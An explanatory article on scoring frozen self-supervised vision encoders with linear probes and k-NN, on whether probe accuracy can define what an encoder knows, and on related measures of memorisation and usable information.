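# Linear-probe and k-NN accuracy on frozen vision encoders as a definition of stored knowledge

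## What a frozen vision encoder is and how linear probes and k-NN score it

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, which a classifier or an image search engine can use instead of the raw pixels. Many encoders learn from images alone, without human labels, so they don't output words like "terrier" that could be marked right or wrong. The usual way to score such an encoder is to freeze it, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and fit a very simple classifier to its features using labelled photographs. The encoder's score is the share of new photographs that this classifier labels correctly.

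Researchers mostly score frozen encoders with two simple classifiers. A linear probe classifies an image using weighted sums of its features. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier finds the k labelled images whose features are most similar to the new image's and takes a vote among their labels. Researchers often treat the resulting accuracy as a measure of what the encoder has learned about the visual world, but whether that is justified depends first on how they compute it.

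### From pixels to features

Most encoders follow one of two designs. The first, a convolutional network, slides small grids of learned weights across the image, layer after layer, so later layers respond to larger regions. ResNet-50, a common example, ends in a 7-by-7 grid of positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the 49 positions gives 2,048 features for the whole image.

The other design is the vision transformer, or ViT, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds another vector that encodes the patch's position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes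 information from all the vectors into each one. The vectors for patches are called patch tokens. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image. It receives information from the other vectors in each layer, and its final state serves as a summary of the image. The "Base" size, ViT-B, has 12 layers, 86 million weights and 768 numbers per token.

An image's features depend on which layer the evaluator picks and, in a vision transformer, on whether the evaluator uses the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or both joined end to end.

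### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on a pretext task, which is built from the images themselves. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared 26 encoders trained this way and sorted most of the algorithms into two families, discriminative and generative.

Discriminative methods train an encoder to produce matching outputs for different views of one image. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, takes two large crops and several small ones from the same photograph and distorts their colours. A "student" network processes all the crops, and a "teacher" network processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop agrees with the teacher's output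 for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Both networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph, so DINO centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to avoid this collapse. Contrastive methods, which are also discriminative, avoid it by pushing apart the outputs for different photographs.

Generative methods hide part of an image and reconstruct it. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which removes a random 75% of the patches, leaving 49 of 196. The encoder processes only those 49. A small second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the missing patches, and the training loss is the mean squared error on those pixels.

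Both families freeze and evaluate only the encoder, which is one part of the network trained on the pretext task. Kaiming He and colleagues discard the decoder after training, and Caron and colleagues remove the "projection head", a few layers that sit on top of DINO's encoder during training.

### The linear probe

Write *f* for the frozen encoder, *x* for an image and *z* = *f*(*x*) for its *d* features. For each class *c* the probe has a list of *d* weights, *w*<sub>c</sub>, and one offset, *b*<sub>c</sub>. It computes a weighted sum for every class and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

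$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(w_j \cdot z + b_j)}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and offsets that minimise the cross-entropy over *N* labelled training images, where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct class of image *i*:

$$L(W, b) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This procedure is called softmax regression. Only *W* and *b* change during the fit. For a new image, the probe outputs the class with the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that class is correct.

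The labels nearly always come from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. Random guessing would score 0.1%. For a ViT-B with 768 features, the probe has 768 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 offsets. That makes 769,000 fitted parameters, under 1% of the number in the encoder.

Alain and Bengio (2016) note in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In principle, the best achievable loss therefore depends only on the features and labels. In practice, people stop the optimiser after a fixed number of passes, so the result also depends on the training recipe. Caron and colleagues trained for 100 passes over ImageNet, using random crops and mirror images of the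 training photographs and a single central crop of each test photograph. They tried several learning rates for each model because accuracy varied considerably with that choice.

The scale of an encoder's features also affects its linear-probe score. Kaiming He and colleagues put a normalising layer between encoder and probe to give every feature a comparable range. The probe remains linear, since one can fold the normalisation into its weights afterwards. Marks and colleagues found that normalising greatly raised the scores of some encoders, particularly ones trained by masking, and made no difference to others such as DINO. A low score without normalisation may therefore be partly due to the scale of the features.

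### The nearest-neighbour vote

k-NN involves no fitting. The evaluator runs the frozen encoder once over every labelled training image and stores the features *z*<sub>i</sub> next to the label *y*<sub>i</sub>. For a test image with features *z*, the evaluator computes the cosine similarity to each stored vector, which depends on the angle between the two and ignores their lengths:

$$s_i = \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_i \rVert}$$

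The *k* training images with the highest similarity form the neighbourhood, *N*<sub>k</sub>. In a plain vote the most frequent label in the neighbourhood wins. In a weighted vote, closer neighbours count for more, and the winner is the class with the largest total

$$v_c = \sum_{i \in N_k} \exp(s_i / \tau) \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where the last factor is 1 if neighbour *i* has label *c* and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ sets how steeply the weights fall off. At the customary τ = 0.07, a neighbour whose similarity is 0.07 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. A very large τ brings back the plain vote, and a very small one leaves the decision to the nearest image or two.

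Caron and colleagues used the weighted vote and found that *k* = 20 consistently worked best. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026) used a plain vote and reported the better of the results for *k* = 10 and *k* = 20. They resized each image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cropped it to the central 224 by 224 pixels.

k-NN has nothing to fit, but it still uses all 1.28 million labels. With a 768-number class token for each image, its stored table holds roughly 980 million numbers.

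### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs only two features, and six labelled photographs of cats and dogs have the features below. The photograph to classify has features (0.96, 0.28). The last column gives the weight exp(*s*/0.07) for each of that photograph's three nearest neighbours, divided by the largest of the three weights.

| Label | Features | Cosine similarity to the query | Relative weight |
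|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 1 |
| cat | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| cat | (1, −1) | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| dog | (−1, 1) | −0.48 | |
| dog | (−1, −1) | −0.88 | |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −0.96 | |

With *k* = 3, the plain vote favors cat two to one, but the weighted vote favors dog by 1 to about 0.31 because the dog at (1, 0) is much closer in angle.

For the linear probe, symmetry does most of the work. Flipping the sign of the second feature leaves the set of cats and the set of dogs as they were, so the best probe gives that feature no weight. Flipping the sign of the first feature swaps cats and dogs, so the offsets cancel. With two classes the softmax then reduces to a single unknown, *a*:

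$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a z_1}}$$

Four of the six photographs lie on the same side as most of their class, and two lie on the wrong side. The total cross-entropy is therefore 4 ln(1 + e<sup>−a</sup>) + 2 ln(1 + e<sup>a</sup>). It is smallest when the probe assigns probability 4/6 to the majority class on each side, which gives *a* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For the query, the probability of cat is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.67</sup>) ≈ 0.66, so the probe predicts cat.

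The probe and the weighted vote used the same features and labels. The probe fitted one straight boundary to all six photographs and misclassified the outlying dog photograph, while the weighted vote gave the test image that photograph's label because the two were close together in feature space.

### Where the protocol came from

In 2016, researchers used linear classifiers on frozen layers for two different purposes. Alain and Bengio, who called them "probes", used them to study the layers of networks trained by ordinary supervised learning. They compared the probe to a thermometer because it can measure how well a linear classifier does at many points in the network without disturbing the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input pixels to 31% after the last block of layers.

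Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, used the same method to evaluate a pretext task. They trained a network to predict a photograph's colours from its greyscale version, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers for the ImageNet categories to each convolutional layer. They used the resulting accuracies to compare training methods, and accuracy began to serve as a way to rank them. The accuracies were low by later standards. The colourisation network's best layer reached 32.6% in a comparison that Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) published in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*.

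Wu and colleagues also objected to the linear classifier because they saw no clear reason why features learned on one task should be linearly separable for the categories of another. Their method trained a network to distinguish each image from all the others by similarity, so they proposed to test it by similarity as well, using the weighted vote given above with *k* = 200 and τ = 0.07. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 46.5% under k-NN and 54.0% under a linear classifier.

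Caron and colleagues reported both scores for DINO in 2021. They added k-NN for the more practical reason that it needs almost no tuning and only one pass over the data. The two scores were not always computed from the same features. For ViT-B, k-NN used the 768 numbers of the class token, while the published linear score used 1,536, the class token joined to the average of the patch tokens. The extra numbers raised the linear score only from 78.0% to 78.2%. For the smaller ViT-S, joining the class tokens of the last four layers raised the linear score from 76.1% to 77.0%, a gain about as large as some of the differences between competing methods.

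| Work | Encoder | Linear probe (%) | k-NN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2018 | ResNet-50 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Caron and colleagues, 2021 | ViT-S, DINO | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Caron and colleagues, 2021 | ViT-B, DINO | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| De Plaen and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50, MULAN | 76.7 | 70.9 |
| De Plaen and colleagues, 2026 | ViT-B, MULAN | 78.3 | 74.2 |

Reporting linear-probe and k-NN accuracy together has since become routine. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) compares DINO with its rivals on both, and also under fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder together with the classifier. De Plaen and colleagues used the same features as DINO for their linear probes on vision transformers when they tested MULAN, their own view-matching method. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of which crops DINO-style training needs, reports k-NN with *k* = 10 and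 a linear probe on the frozen class token, and describes this as standard practice. The same procedure works with datasets other than ImageNet. The *Benchmark* documentation for VISSL, a software library for self-supervised vision, includes ready-made linear evaluations for flowers, traffic signs, satellite images and counting objects in a synthetic scene.

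## Treating probe accuracy as the definition of what a vision model knows

To rank encoders by linear-probe or k-NN accuracy, researchers only have to follow the same procedure each time. To read the accuracy as a measure of what an encoder knows, they also need a definition of knowledge, and the procedure has to supply it. Papers rarely write that definition out. With its conditions included, it is this:

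> An encoder *f* knows a label set *L* to degree *a* if a probe from family *F*, trained on *n* labelled images from a distribution *D*, reaches accuracy *a* on new images from *D*.

In symbols,

$$a(f, L, F, n, D) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n} \, \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[ h_S(f(x)) = y \right]$$

Here *S* is a sample of *n* labelled images, *h*<sub>S</sub> is the classifier that the fitting procedure selects from *F* using *S*, and *y* is the label that *L* assigns to image *x*. The encoder *f* includes the choice of layer and pooling. For k-NN, training means storing the *n* images with their labels.

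DINO's linear score with a ViT-B is 78.2%. Here *f* outputs the class token joined to the average patch token, *L* is the 1,000 ImageNet categories, *F* is the set of linear classifiers on 1,536 features, *n* is about 1.28 million, and *D* is whatever process produced the photographs in ImageNet. The published score is an estimate from 50,000 test images. If those are a random sample from *D*, its standard error is √(0.782 × 0.218 / 50,000), or about 0.18 percentage points.

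Probe accuracy also depends on the fitting procedure, which the words "trained on" leave out. Two papers that both report the performance of a linear probe used different procedures. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a study of contrastive training, fitted each probe to 80% of the labelled training images for 100 passes, at a learning rate of 0.0003. It trained five probes per encoder because the starting weights and the order of the images affect the result. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) started its probes at a learning rate of 0.1, over 300 times higher, and trained them for at most 50 passes, with a rule for stopping early.

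### Claims that leave the conditions out

Descriptions of probing often present the score as a property of the encoder alone. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) gives the usual formula for linear-probe accuracy, then describes the result as the amount of class-discriminative information already in the representation. That description omits the label set, the number of labelled images and the fitting procedure.

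A robotics example shows why a probe's score can't literally be the amount of information in a representation. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the three-dimensional positions of a robot's wrist and of the object it is handling. The paper scores the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average position, and describes it as a measure of how much information the representation contains. But *R*² can fall far below zero when a probe extrapolates badly to new scenes, so the paper reports anything under −1 as −1. A representation can't contain a negative amount of information. The negative scores come from the probe's errors on scenes unlike those it was fitted to.

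"The model learned semantic features" leaves out even more detail. "Semantic" replaces a particular list of categories with meaning in general, and "learned" attributes the features to training, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes the same habit in neural network research generally, where people train a linear probe, get a high score, and declare that the network represents the property.

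### Can a procedure define a concept?

Operationalism, the idea that a measurement procedure can define a concept, has a long history of criticism. It goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). His main example was length. We measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler and the distance to a star by long chains of reasoning about light, and Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts under one name. He allowed scientists to keep the single name if the two procedures agreed within experimental error wherever both applied.

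By that rule, linear-probe accuracy and k-NN accuracy define different kinds of knowledge. DINO's ViT-B scores 2.1 points higher with a linear probe than with k-NN, and this gap is more than ten times the standard error of either score.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that defining concepts by measurement procedures would multiply them without end. If probe accuracy defined knowledge, each new training recipe or number of labelled images would define another kind of knowledge, and nothing would connect these kinds. Donald Gillies, also a philosopher, pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures that concept correctly, because it does so by definition.

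This second objection is a serious one for probing because researchers do correct their scores. Marks and colleagues found that normalising the features greatly raised the linear-probe scores of some encoders trained by masking. The natural conclusion is that the earlier scores underestimated what those encoders knew. Someone who defines knowledge as accuracy cannot conclude this, and can only say that the encoders have little of one kind of knowledge and more of another.

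The weaker reading treats accuracy as a fallible sign of what an encoder knows. Bridgman moved in this direction, and later conceded that his statement went too far when taken out of context. According to the philosopher of science Uljana Feest, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists used operational definitions in this provisional way. Edward Tolman defined a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he did not deny that hunger was also a feeling.

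If accuracy is only a sign of what an encoder knows, someone has to show that it is a good one. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote the classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The problem is easy when a test has an independent criterion. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who gives the test, measures the criterion separately on the same people and computes a correlation. A college could check an entrance exam against later grades, for example. No such criterion exists for what an encoder knows, so researchers have to establish construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the unobservable property they have in mind. They can only do that by combining several kinds of evidence.

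Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. They write an inference from scores as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, where the measurement *M* supports the conclusion *I* only together with assumptions *A*, and each assumption needs its own evidence. One of their cases is ImageNet as a measure of progress in image classification. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original method, existing classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how good a model is.

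Their inferences extend only to image classification, and saying that an encoder knows something requires further assumptions.

### From the score to stored knowledge

People who read probe accuracy as stored knowledge seldom spell out their reasoning, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Training fixed the encoder's weights before the probe saw any labels.
2. The probe is too simple to work out the categories by itself.
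3. So whatever the probe finds was already in the features.
4. The pretext task put it there, and what training puts into a network is knowledge stored in its weights.
5. So the probe's accuracy measures how much the encoder knows.

The claim about timing is true of the weights, but labels can still influence which encoder gets reported. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* chose among training settings by the probes' validation accuracy, which is reasonable but means that labels helped select the encoder. Scoring the encoder on categories that nobody used during its development would test how much this matters. Recht's experiment is indirect evidence that the effect on rankings is small, at least for supervised classifiers, which researchers had tuned for years against the same ImageNet test images.

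The claim that the probe is too simple to do the task on its own has good support for linear probes on photographs. Alain and Bengio's linear classifier got only 1% of images right from pixels, so most of a 70% or 80% score must come from the encoder. More powerful probes need their own check. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a high-capacity probe may learn the task itself, and recommends reading accuracy together with the probe's complexity. It is also unclear how simple k-NN is, since it uses nearly one billion stored numbers on ImageNet. The direct test of what a probe can do without the encoder's help is to measure its accuracy on pixels or on randomly assigned labels.

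Suppose both claims hold. Then the information was in the features, since a probe given only *f*(*x*) cannot use anything about the image that *f* discarded. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* distinguishes two very different ways this can happen, both of which produce the same high score. The property may account for most of the variation in the features, so that the network has in some sense organised its representation around it. Or the features may be a large set of numbers from which the property can be read linearly, even though it accounts for only a small share of their variation. Measuring that share would distinguish the two cases, but probe accuracy does not measure it.

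The step from features to stored knowledge is the weakest. Only the accuracy above what the same probe achieves on an untrained network can be credited to the pretext task. Calling the result knowledge also suggests that the network uses it, but *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that linear-probe accuracy measures what is linearly accessible, whether or not the full network uses it.

### What the labelled images supply

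Even if every step held, some of the finished classifier's knowledge would come from the labelled set rather than the encoder. An encoder trained only on images is not given names such as "terrier", so the labelled set has to supply them.

The score depends on which photographs are grouped together, not on the names of the groups. If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" on every photograph in both the training and test sets, the fitted probe swaps its two lists of weights and its accuracy stays the same. The same holds for any reshuffling of 1,000 category names.

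The labelled set also determines which groups the probe separates. Labelling the same photographs by animal or by whether the scene is indoors would lead the probe to draw different boundaries through the same features. The encoder determines only how well a boundary of the permitted shape can separate the chosen groups.

Some systems keep the two contributions separate. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) describes a classifier made of a fixed encoder and an external store of image features with their labels. Users can add information to the store without any training, so the system can gain a category while the encoder's weights don't change. If "knowing" a category means being able to name it, only the system as a whole has learned the new one.

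*DINO-KNN* (2026) does something similar for regions within an image. It stores every patch of a few reference images with its label, then labels the patches of a new image by their nearest neighbours. With three reference images, the predicted regions overlapped the correct ones by an average of 54.2% across four sets of natural images and 39.0% across four sets of medical ones, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. On CAMUS, one of the medical datasets, the score was 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three random seeds. The encoder was the same throughout and the method involves no training, so much of that variation probably comes from the choice of reference images.

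### What "stored" can mean in a model that asserts nothing

A frozen encoder makes no statements, so it can't be right or wrong about what a terrier is in the way a person can. For such a model, "stored knowledge" could mean at least three things, and probe accuracy is better evidence for some of them than for others.

"Stored knowledge" can mean information about the image the encoder is processing. Philosophers have long explained representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this tradition to probing, because a probe is used to test for this kind of link between a network's internal state and the world. The activations hold this information only until the next image arrives, so "stored" is a strange word for it.

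It also leaves little room for error. In Fred Dretske's version of the theory, a state can only carry information that is true. If a probe labels a husky as a wolf, the procedure can't determine whether the encoder misrepresented the dog or the probe decoded the features incorrectly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that ordinary probing recovers a concept, such as "cat", rather than a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". Researchers have gone further with networks trained on the board game Othello, where a probe can test for a complete claim about a particular square, but an ImageNet probe only assigns one category to each photograph.

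The second meaning is a lasting ability. An encoder's weights stay the same from image to image, and they let it produce features that separate terriers from tabbies in photographs it has never processed before. This meaning fits probe accuracy best, since the test uses new images. The ability still depends on both the encoder, which turns the photographs into features, and the probe, which uses labels to sort those features into classes.

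Finally, a network can store details of individual training images. Probe accuracy on new images doesn't directly measure this, because the encoder wasn't trained on those images.

### Déjà vu memorisation

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to detect such particulars. Given a training photograph of a black swan on a lake, for example, the method takes a crop that contains only water and tests whether the encoder's features for that crop reveal the swan.

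A correct answer could come from general knowledge, since water often appears with waterbirds. The experiment controls for this by comparing two encoders of the same design, trained on two sets of ImageNet photographs, A and B. It tests only photographs that belong to just one of these sets. A third set, X, supplies the labelled images for k-NN. For a photograph in A, both encoders process the largest background crop that avoids the marked box around the object. For each encoder, the 100 nearest images in X then vote on the category of the missing object. Both encoders can use the general association between water and birds, but only one was trained on the photograph. If the vote is right with that encoder and wrong with the other, the photograph counts as memorised.

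Meehan and colleagues focused on VICReg, a method that matches the features of different views of an image while keeping the features varied and uncorrelated. After 1,000 passes over the training data, the vote was right with the encoder trained on the photograph and wrong with the other encoder in over 15% of cases. The reverse, which can happen only by chance, occurred in under 5%. They subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense. For the 1% of photographs on which the neighbours agreed most, the vote named the hidden object correctly nearly 95% of the time.

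They then compared memorisation with a standard sign of overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's training and test accuracy. Their "déjà vu score" is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders, each on its most confident 20% of photographs. With 300,000 training images, the score rose from under 10% after 250 passes to over 30% after 1,000, while the linear-probe gap changed by only a few percentage points. Changing a setting in VICReg's training loss also changed the score a great deal but had very little effect on the probe's validation accuracy. SimCLR, a contrastive method, and Barlow Twins, which is closer to VICReg, had similar probe accuracies but very different amounts of memorisation. Two encoders with equal knowledge of ImageNet, as defined by probe accuracy, can therefore differ widely in what they retain about individual photographs.

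ImageNet's labels don't cover some of what the encoders retained. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but for some training photographs of European badgers, the background crop alone led to neighbours that were all European badgers, and for some of American badgers, the neighbours were all American. Even perfect accuracy on an ImageNet probe wouldn't show whether an encoder had retained that distinction. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

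Most of these measurements used the output of the projection head, or projector, which researchers normally discard before evaluation, keeping only the backbone. In VICReg, memorisation was strong at the projector's output but nearly zero at the end of the backbone. SimCLR's backbone showed about as much memorisation as its projector. The 10% figure may therefore be far too high for the frozen encoders in benchmark tables, and the true amount depends on the training method.

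### Later measurements of memorisation

Meehan's test needs a second encoder trained on different images, which is impractical for models that other people have already trained. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replaced the second encoder with an ordinary classifier that learns to guess the object from the background. They applied the test to released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. All of them memorised less than versions trained with the same methods on a 300,000-image subset of ImageNet.

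Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets caused the difference. Meehan's results are some evidence against this, because the déjà vu score barely changed between 100,000 and 500,000 images. The new test is better at measuring totals than at identifying individual photographs. Different reference models agreed on whether the object could be guessed from the background for only about 40% of photographs.

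Both tests need labels, which limits them to objects that somebody has named. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, proposed a score called SSLMem that needs none. It compares encoders *f*, trained with image *x*, to encoders *g*, trained without it:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''} \lVert g(x') - g(x'') \rVert - \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''} \lVert f(x') - f(x'') \rVert$$

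Here *x*′ and *x*″ are two randomly altered views of *x*. The score is high if training on *x* made the features of its views much more alike than they would otherwise be. The researchers rescale it to run from −1 to 1. For a small masked autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the score averaged 0.31 on images that only *f* was trained on and about 0 on images that both models were trained on. Accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes through the training data, but memorisation kept rising.

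The same team argues that memorisation helps encoders generalise. When they removed the most memorised images from the training data and retrained the encoder, linear-probe accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random. In an ImageNet experiment that also involved fine-tuning the encoder for another task, removing the 20,000 most memorised images lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random images lowered it to 67.6%. That 1.1-point gap is about as large as the reported spread of each figure. The most memorised images also tend to be unusual, so accuracy may have fallen because the training data became less varied rather than because the encoder lost those memories.

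The two ways of measuring memorisation don't always agree. Wang and colleagues computed both for three encoders trained on ImageNet photographs:

| Encoder | SSLMem | Déjà vu memorisation (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.271 | 21.3 | 60.4 |
| DINO | 0.309 | 20.1 | 68.2 |
| VICReg | 0.311 | 20.6 | 69.1 |

MAE has the lowest score on one measure and the highest on the other, although the déjà vu scores differ by only about a percentage point. The researchers suspect that MAE's heavy masking ties backgrounds closely to objects, and that the déjà vu test detects this. Bridgman would have said that the two measures define two different concepts of memorisation.

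In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) applied the label-free score layer by layer. In a small convolutional encoder trained with SimCLR, the score rose from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth. In a small vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder, the last block's fully connected layer added about twice as much to the score as its attention layer. By this measure, the encoder retains traces of individual training images even after the projector is discarded. Wang and colleagues also stopped training a DINO and an MAE encoder early so that both had a linear-probe accuracy of about 60% on ImageNet. These two encoders showed similar amounts of memorisation in similar places, unlike Meehan's SimCLR and Barlow Twins encoders, which differed widely in déjà vu despite similar accuracy.

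## Information in the features and information a probe can reach

Describing a probe's accuracy as the amount of information in the features also conflicts with information theory's exact definition of that amount. An encoder cannot add information about an image's category under that definition, yet probes score far better on good features than on pixels.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a category *Y* is its entropy, *H*(*Y*), roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes on average to identify the category. For 1,000 equally common categories that is log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If *Z* stands for an image's features, *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has them, and the mutual information is the difference:

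$$I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

If the features always narrowed the category to two equally likely candidates, one bit of uncertainty would remain, and the mutual information would be 8.97 bits. Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to work out *Y* from *Z*.

The data-processing inequality says that processing an image cannot increase its information about the category. For an encoder *f* and an image *X*,

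$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

The features cannot contain more information than the image, because anyone who has the image can run the encoder on it. They contain the same amount if the encoder is invertible, meaning that one can recover the image from its features. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists this invariance to invertible transformations among the properties of mutual information that matter most for deep networks.

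Raw pixels hold at least as much information about the category as any features an encoder computes from them. Yet Alain and Bengio's linear probe reached only 1% accuracy on ImageNet pixels, while a linear probe on DINO's features reaches 78%. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much information is present, since DINO can't add information about the category that the pixels lack.

### An encoder that returns pixels and one that encrypts them

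An encoder can keep all the information an image contains about its category without having learned anything from photographs. For example, one encoder could return the image's pixels unchanged, and another could encrypt the whole image with a fixed secret key and return the result as a list of numbers. Both are invertible, so neither loses any of that information.

A linear probe would again score about 1% on the pixel encoder. On the encrypting encoder it would score at chance, because the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key. k-NN would also score at chance there, except on exact duplicates of stored photographs. Changing one pixel scrambles the entire output, so the outputs for two different photographs of the same terrier are no more alike than those for photographs of different objects.

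"Information in the features" is a poor definition of an encoder's stored knowledge, because an encoder that returns the image unchanged keeps all the information. Such an encoder can still get a low probe score, so a low score does not show that information is missing.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained encoders that are invertible by design on the top halves of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A linear classifier on the pixels identified about 85% of the digits, and a simple neural network about 94%, so the pixels held information that the linear classifier missed. Linear accuracy on the encoders' outputs rose above this 85% baseline during training, although the mutual information between the images and the outputs could not change. The researchers also trained an encoder of the same design to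 make linear classification as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below the baseline, again with no information lost. They note that a PNG file also preserves an image exactly, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on its bits than on the pixels.

*i-RevNet* (2018) describes an invertible network trained with labels on full-size ImageNet photographs. Running the network backwards from its last layer recovered the photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million. Its classification error rate was 26.7%, against 24.7% for an ordinary ResNet of similar size, so a network can classify photographs well without discarding information. On a subset of 100 categories, the accuracy of a linear classifier and of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier rose steadily from layer to layer. Both classifiers used features averaged over positions in the image, which loses information,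 but the layers before the averaging had only rearranged it.

### Information for a limited reader

To measure that rearrangement, one has to say who is reading the features. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a version of mutual information that does this. They start from a family *V* of allowed prediction rules. Each rule *h* takes the features *z* and assigns a probability to every category. The uncertainty that remains for a reader limited to *V* is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can reach:

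$$H_V(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{h \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log h(y \mid z)\right]$$

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who gets no features and can only predict how common each category is. V-information is the improvement that the features bring:

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$$

The family *V* must include rules that ignore the features, so V-information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictions of a numerical quantity with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, V-information equals *R*² times the quantity's variance.

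For a linear probe, *V* is the set of softmax rules, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *Z*) is the smallest cross-entropy the probe can reach. The six cat and dog photographs from the example in the first section show how this differs from mutual information. If those six were the only photographs, an unlimited reader could look up each one, since no two have the same features, and would gain the full 1 bit. The best linear probe gave the correct class a probability of 2/3 for four photographs and 1/3 for two, an average loss of 0.92 bits. The information usable by a linear reader is the difference, 0.08 bits.

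Processing can increase V-information because the argument for the data-processing inequality assumes that someone with the image could run the encoder, and a reader limited to weighted sums can't run a deep network. Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but a reader who can only process ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting it creates usable information, as an encoder does when it turns pixels into features.

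An encoder can increase the information usable by a probe only if it computes something the probe could not compute itself. A linear transformation of the features can't increase the information usable by a linear probe, because the probe could include that transformation in its own weights.

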